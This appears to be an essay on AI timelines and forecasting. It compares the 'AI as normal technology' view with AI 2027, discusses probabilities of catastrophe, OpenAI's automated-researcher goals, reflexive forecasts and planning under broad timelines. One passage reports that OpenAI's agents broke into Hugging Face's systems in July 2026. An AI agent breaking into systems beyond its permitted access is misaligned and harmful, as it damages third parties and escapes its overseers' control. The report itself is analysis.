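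Scott Alexander disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, beginning with their claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that their view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and stresses how large the changes from superintelligent AI may be.

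Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In their view, the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. In legal services, they say, competition is so strong that rivals can use productivity gains to try to outdo each other, without much benefit to society. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the court still has to read them all.

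This answer is convincing for laws, liability and agreements between organisations. An AI system that could write better air traffic control software could not make a government buy it. But the answer is much weaker for missing skills or badly connected software, because better AI could solve those problems. How far the electricity comparison applies depends on how much of the delay comes from each kind of obstacle, which will differ between industries. A hospital, for example, has to wait for many more regulators than a software company does.

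### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people cannot even agree on how quickly AI is spreading now. One reason is that many confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but this shows only that they can use it. Measuring diffusion requires finding out how many people use it, for how long and for what.

A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early adopters, and that the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

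Their better evidence is about how people use the product. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that selects such a model automatically, and use rose dramatically. The low figure shows that people can ignore a useful capability for a long time. But if habit had been the main obstacle, use should not have risen so quickly after a change to the product.

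Doctors provide a closer comparison with the factories. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. If a technology spreads along an S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each year. David's figures for electric motors imply growth of about 16% a year, and Damron's, which rise from 10% of factory power in 1900 to 80% in 1930, imply about 13%. At either rate, 11% would become a little over 12% after a year. This use of AI spread at about the pace of electric motors, although the survey figures are rounded and are consistent with anything from no growth in the ratio to growth of more than 20%. They also come from a period when AI systems were much less capable.

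In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an article by the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter, which is named *AI as Normal Technology* after their essay. Thompson agreed with them about the labour market because economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. This further evidence fits slow diffusion, but it also fits most of the rival forecasts, which expected large effects on employment only later. It therefore favours Narayanan and Kapoor only slightly over the AI 2027 team.

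AI revenue is evidence for faster diffusion. In 2025 it exceeded the forecasts of both AI 2027 and Epoch AI's survey, and customers who spend that much are probably doing more than trying AI out. Still, the leading AI company's revenue of $20 billion a year is less than a thousandth of American GDP, and companies can pay for AI without changing how they work.

A fairer test would compare an early stage with a later one in the same industry. Researchers could compare how much more code programmers write with AI with how much more software their companies release, and the share of companies that use AI with the share whose earnings have changed because of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the early measure in each pair will rise years before the later one. If the later measure catches up within two or three years in several industries, electricity was the wrong model for how AI spreads.

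### What would count against them

Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). They do not think RSI would lead to superintelligence, because companies would still face the same obstacles outside the laboratory. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

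"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, but the wording matters. If an AI system changed people's opinions more effectively than trained campaigners did, that would count against the spirit of the second prediction without refuting it, because people can change their minds without acting against their interests.

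Other parts of their position are harder to test. Their central claim is that AI affects society through a long chain of causes, with many points at which people can intervene. They call this claim almost tautological and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. Asked by the AI 2027 team what the world would look like in 2027, they said much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They consider such scenarios meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence, and call their own view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

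A prescription can be good advice whatever happens, but it is not evidence that change will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI's effects on society three to five years from now are anyone's guess. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical predictions they found eerily accurate but whose social predictions, as Kokotajlo conceded, mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting only the pace of change, not its content, that pace also depends on what governments, employers and customers choose to do, so their forecast has some of the uncertainty they find in his.

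### What they and the AI 2027 team agree on

In July 2025, some people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, and with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement.

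The statement defines *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually. They also agree that AI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

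That gives Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast a deadline of about 2035. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, so if it hasn't arrived by 2035, that will count heavily against their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

Until 2029 the two sides expect much the same. They think AI systems may outscore experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks leading companies were using in 2025. They would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. They expect the world of early 2029 to look basically as it does today, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. Because both sides share these expectations, whether they prove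 right or wrong will do little to show which side has the better forecast.

AI 2027 treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think success on a benchmark can leave the underlying job almost as hard to automate as before. Better evidence about what high scores mean would help decide between the two views before 2035, and both sides say they are working on ways to measure this.

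### Should governments use probabilities of catastrophe?

The slow spread of AI through companies offers little protection against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They therefore keep their arguments about jobs and danger separate, and a reader can accept one without the other. Their case against urgent restrictions on AI depends partly on a view about probability.

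*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government that limits what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that a probability alone is not one. For human extinction through AI, the paper argues that neither induction from past cases, nor deduction from a theory, nor a forecaster's judgement can provide that justification.

Induction works for car insurance, where insurers have records of many similar drivers. The choice of reference class might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these is evidence about whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

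Astronomers can partly deduce the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, that leaves open whether people could control it.

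Forecasters are left to rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Combining the answers does not help much if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks.

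Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they say a rational forecaster who is unsure should report the top of her range. This goes too far, because a forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the score rewards reporting the average.

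Defenders of such probabilities reply that a government that refuses to use a number still has to make the judgement. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On cost alone, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it must think that the risk is lower, that the measure would work less well, or that it has other drawbacks, such as a loss of freedom. If she writes down a number, others can at least see which of these she believes.

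The example also shows that a probability of extinction does not include what a government needs to know, which is how much a measure would reduce the risk. One reader of the essay compared AI with asteroids, where forecasters can easily define the risk if nobody does anything. Doing nothing is hard to define for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to meet customer demand.

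Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say such restrictions are likely to increase the risk, and they have no better reference class for this claim than their opponents have for a high probability of disaster.

"AI as Normal Technology" answers that the two sides have different burdens of proof. People who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates, while those who oppose the limits need not prove that the risk is low. This is a principle about legitimate government, and many people will accept it for burdensome restrictions such as a ban on open models. But it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is, and a government could accept it and still decide that a danger of this size justifies some precautions on weak evidence.

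Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and would still be worth having if the risk were negligible. The second reader asked that such policies also be good enough if the risk is high. Some measures in the joint statement, such as independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, come close to meeting both conditions. They are much less disruptive than a halt to AI development, and they would help a government notice sooner if it had misjudged the danger. But they might not be enough if the danger is as great as AI 2027 suggests, and deciding whether to adopt anything stricter would again require estimating how likely that is.

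## Forecasts used as targets and planning assumptions

Governments may have to act before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the companies that build it hope to influence the date. A company can announce a date and try to meet it, and a ministry can base its plans on a date or a range of dates, without needing to know that the date is right. But once people have acted on a forecast, it becomes harder to tell whether it was a good one.

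### How Moore's law became a schedule

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. It roughly did, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The chip industry later adopted his extrapolation, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. Sarma and colleagues explain that the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans.

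Chipmakers need a common schedule because none of them can make denser chips alone. They depend on other companies for the machines that print finer patterns, for purer materials and for design software, and each of these takes years to develop. If one supplier is ready three years before the others, it has spent its money too early. With a shared date, each can invest in the expectation that the others will be ready too. Competition did the rest. In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that left the curve would fall behind. (Sarma and colleagues take the quotation from a 2004 dissertation by Robert Schaller.)

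The first ten years are therefore the best evidence of Moore's foresight, since nobody had yet organised the industry around his forecast. Later decades mostly show that chipmakers could keep to a demanding schedule when they all tried, but also that the schedule was physically possible, which effort alone could not have guaranteed. Chipmakers also wanted to keep raising processor clock speeds, but progress slowed sharply in the mid-2000s because the chips became too hot. The roadmap is also a more ordinary explanation for some of the regularity that Kurzweil attributed to a law of technological evolution.

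### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information nevertheless described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A goal differs from a prediction because people can sincerely pursue a goal they expect to miss.

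On 6 September 2026 the company announced in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often its agents succeeded on their own:

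| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The claim may be fair, since human interns also need help. But the success rates OpenAI highlighted only cover tasks of up to one working day, while its definition includes tasks that take a few days. Altman's written summary of the goal in 2025 mentioned hundreds of thousands of chips but no test or success rate, so nobody outside the company could have declared the goal missed. OpenAI later chose the definition, the tasks and the AI classifier that judged the results, and it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

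The goal for 2028 has the same problem. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. A system could meet the last description without meeting either of the others. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman preferred to build an automated researcher and "define what that means" rather than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. An automated researcher could be a clearer target than AGI, but only if OpenAI publishes the definition and the test before March 2028.

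### What a company proves by meeting its own date

A company that meets its own target may have accurately predicted how fast the technology would improve, but it may also have chosen an easy target, worked harder than planned, or measured generously. Suppose a company with good foresight would declare success on time in 80% of cases, and one with poor foresight but a free choice of measure would do so in 60%. The company with good foresight is then only about 1.3 times as likely to declare success. If an outside body set and ran the test, and this lowered the second company's success rate to 30% but left the first's at 80%, the company with good foresight would be about 2.7 times as likely to pass.

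OpenAI increased its effort. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, says that the time agents worked for each researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for every day. The results have improved much less. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, so the small difference between them may not be a real acceleration. OpenAI has shown that its researchers now delegate a great deal of work to AI, but not that this work makes an automated researcher likely by a particular month.

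### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Reflexivity*, which Popper called the Oedipus effect, is the influence of a prediction on what it predicts. Kant hoped for a mild form of it when he wrote that people who expect progress may hasten it. A forecast that AGI is near can speed up development by attracting investors and researchers, or lead alarmed governments or AI companies to slow it down.

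Either reaction makes the forecast harder to grade. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2036 if nobody had published a date, but a forecast of 2030 attracts enough investment to bring it forward to 2030. The forecaster looks exactly right, and a rival who said 2036 looks six years off, even though the rival judged the technology correctly. If instead the 2030 forecast leads governments to restrict AI, and AGI arrives in 2036, the forecaster can say the warning worked and critics can say she was wrong. Nobody can tell from the arrival date which of them is right.

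People may even issue a warning to prevent what it predicts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, and asks governments to halt its development or regulate it strictly. If governments did so, nobody would find out whether the warning was correct.

Such an effect is hard to measure, as the events of 2026 show. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That break-in, rather than a forecast, led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its security. The restrictions that followed on 7 August were closer to a response to a forecast, because OpenAI imposed them on preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

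In the week after those restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI used for models of Astra's class fell by a further 59%. But teams moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The total across the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%, based on its percentages. By September people were debating whether to slow AI development more generally, and OpenAI argued that they should also discuss where computing power goes when a new rule blocks its original use. If AGI arrives years later than someone predicted, these two episodes will explain very little of the delay, though a long halt covering all large models would explain much more.

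The AI Futures Project's dates assume development at full speed, which avoids some of this ambiguity. But if development slows, anyone judging the dates still has to estimate what would have happened without the slowdown.

A forecaster can also try to account for the reaction to her forecast. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% if nobody publishes a figure, and every 10 points in a published forecast make governments cautious enough to lower the chance by 4 points. If she publishes 50%, the chance falls to 30%. If she publishes 36%, it falls to about 36%, which matches her forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. To find it, she would have to know how strongly governments, investors and rival companies react, and nobody knows this for AI.

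### Are the companies describing fate or their own plans?

Some critics object less to the dates than to the stories company leaders tell about them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman describes history as a path from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up the whole research effort as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this makes particular decisions by companies and investors look like the next stage of history. Anyone who wants a different pace, or different people in charge, then seems to be resisting history rather than disagreeing with a company.

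Barkett finds the same structure in Altman's and Amodei's essays. Each author plays down the role of prophet and then makes sweeping predictions, presents AI as the next step in human progress, admits risks without changing the conclusion, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable. This is a fair description of Altman's essay, which deals with the risks very briefly, but it fits Amodei's less well. Amodei discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world. Barkett accepts that this is a real attempt to set bounds, but still treats Amodei's caution as a way to gain authority. If both confidence and caution count as signs of the same strategy, it is hard to say what Amodei could have written to count against the theory.

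A larger study, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), classifies Amodei differently. Pérez-Urbina coded the sentences of 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors. Ten of the texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with a claim that technology is either the essential, the main or the inevitable driver of progress. Altman's essay was strongly one-sided, but Pérez-Urbina uses Amodei's as an example of a more benign optimism, tempered by objections and by solutions that do not rely on technology.

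In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine one text each from the investor Marc Andreessen and two of the AI industry's opponents, MIRI and DAIR, a research institute that concentrates on AI's present harms. They argue that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined, and so narrow the choices that governments consider. This seems wrong about MIRI, which thinks disaster will follow if someone builds superintelligent AI, but calls for a halt because it thinks people can still choose not to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also report an earlier study of four countries' AI strategies, which found that promises about AI can commit governments to pursuing it, because they need a return once they have invested.

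These are studies of texts, and they contain no evidence about whether readers came to see AI as inevitable. Barkett also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. A company can want something to happen, profit from saying that it will, and still have good reason to expect it. For example, when an experienced construction company announces that a bridge will open in 2028, the announcement is both a goal and a well-founded forecast, because the company has drawings, money and a record of finished bridges.

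How much this reply helps OpenAI depends on what work remains. If an automated researcher mostly needs more computing power and engineering (what Armstrong and Sotala call grind), OpenAI's budget and plans are good evidence for its date. If it needs an idea nobody has had yet (insight), they are much weaker evidence. OpenAI has also finished only one comparable project, and it judged that one itself.

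The critics are right that a forecast about what people will build includes assumptions about what they will decide. "OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028" assumes that the company keeps trying, that its methods work and that nobody stops it. Only the assumption about methods concerns technology. OpenAI acknowledged this in September 2026, when it wrote that rapid self-improvement by AI is not necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on human control and democratic choices. Readers who see only the date would not know that OpenAI considers this decision open.

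### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues think governments should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures, and spend less time debating when AGI will arrive. The language models that drafted most of their RAND report invented some references and misattributed some quotations. Sarma and colleagues corrected the ones they found, but at least two factual errors remain. They repeat Armstrong and Sotala's original comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on mislabelled data. They also say that the surveyed date for full automation of labour depends on deployment, but AI Impacts asked only when full automation would be feasible.

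Neither error affects the advice on planning. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments first invest in what will be useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as staff who understand AI and the ability to test new systems and track their progress. Other policies make sense only if powerful AI arrives at a certain time. Strict safety rules in the near future assume that it will come soon, while waiting to help displaced workers assumes that it will come late. Planners should say which assumption each policy relies on, so they know what to reconsider when the evidence changes.

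Governments should also choose the right kind of evidence for each policy. A government should respond to a dangerous ability as soon as a developer demonstrates it, even if nobody can buy the AI system yet. It can wait for job losses before it pays out more unemployment benefit, but it has to build the payment system years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how their dates would change under different policies, since a probability alone doesn't show this.

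The proposed triggers for reassessment are harder to use than they look. One of them is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figures support three different answers:

- **By working time,** it had happened at OpenAI by mid-August, when agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, or about 76% of the total.
- **By success without help,** it was close in October for tasks of two to four hours (46%), but less so for longer ones (35%).
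- **By ideas,** it was far off, since iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models.

Sarma and colleagues seem to have expected this difficulty. In a later chapter they warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because people will dispute what a threshold means and the right response depends on circumstances. They also note that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy much. But this history also supports firmer commitments, because a government that is completely free to interpret each threshold can explain all of them away. It could instead commit to a public review once a measure chosen in advance passes a set value, and leave the policy open until then.

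### A wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners should adopt a broad distribution rather than a short or long timeline. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and he thinks nobody has good enough grounds to dismiss most of them. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred.

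Many forecasters known for a single date have broad distributions. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by American presidential terms. The probability is 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

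Expert disagreement is a good reason for a wide range of dates, but it does not determine exactly how to spread probability across that range. Ord's 10% for the next three years is still a judgement. His description of two common mistakes is better supported. Some ministers will hear that experts are uncertain and pick whichever credible date suits them. Others will wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures.

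Slow projects can still be worth starting under a broad distribution of arrival dates. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book needs to have an effect. A new book about the risks of AI therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he once thought it was too late to write one. He thinks that people who work on AI safety undervalue slow projects, including new research fields and organisations. He also sees a reason to act early, because each contribution counts for more now, when fewer people work on the problem than will later.

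### When the median gives the wrong plan

Suppose an agency can fund only one of two plans in 2026: founding a new research field or building a team to test AI systems. The field would be ready just before 2038 and be worth 100 units. The team would be ready in 2029 and be worth 70. Either plan is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before it is ready. The chances in the table come from Ord's distribution.

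| Plan | Value if AI arrives in 2038 | Chance that it is ready in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research field | 100 | About 50% | 50 |
| Testing team | 70 | 90% | 63 |

A planner who treats the median forecast as the date AI will arrive would found the research field. The testing team is better across the whole distribution, because it is also useful if AI arrives in the 2030s, before the field is ready. But a faster option is not always worth its lower value. If the research field could be ready in five years, its expected value would be 80, and it would be the better plan.

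The agency can make this choice without Ord's exact figures. The testing team is better whenever the chance that AI arrives after the start of 2038 is less than 70% of the chance that it arrives after 2029. For Ord this ratio is about 56% (0.5/0.9). For Kokotajlo, whose forecast concerns a slightly different kind of AI, it is at most about 33% (0.24/0.72). Both forecasts favor the testing team, although their medians are eight years apart. A forecast that gives AI only a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 20% chance by the start of 2038 has a ratio of 82%, which favors the research field.

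In practice an agency would usually divide its money among the plans, because the first million spent on a plan tends to achieve more than the last. The probabilities would then affect how much it gives each one.

### Can planners do without probabilities?

Some methods of choosing a plan appear to need no probabilities. In one, an agency works out how much worse each plan does than the best available plan in each scenario, then chooses the plan whose largest loss is smallest. If AI arrives before 2029, neither plan helps. If it arrives between 2029 and 2038, an agency that chose the research field loses the 70 units that the testing team would have provided. If it arrives later, an agency that chose the testing team loses 30 units. The testing team has the smaller maximum loss, so by this method the agency should choose it.

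But this result depends on which scenarios are on the list. If the agency leaves out arrival between 2029 and 2038 because it finds those dates implausible, the research field becomes the preferred choice. Excluding a scenario as implausible is a rough judgement of probability. Defence planners make the same kind of judgement when they prepare for contingencies that are plausible as well as serious, since they could invent any number of serious ones.

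Sarma and colleagues face the same problem when they discuss costs. They advise governments to base security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous system is much worse than building a testing centre too early. They admit that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending if pushed far enough. To decide where to stop, a government has to compare the likelihood of the danger with the likelihood that the money would do more good elsewhere.

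Planners can therefore manage without a date, and often without exact probabilities, but they still need to know roughly how likely the main possibilities are. Ord compares a minister who ignores early arrival to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. At 20% the mayor should probably evacuate people, while at one in a million a warning siren might be enough, and the word "plausible" could describe either probability.
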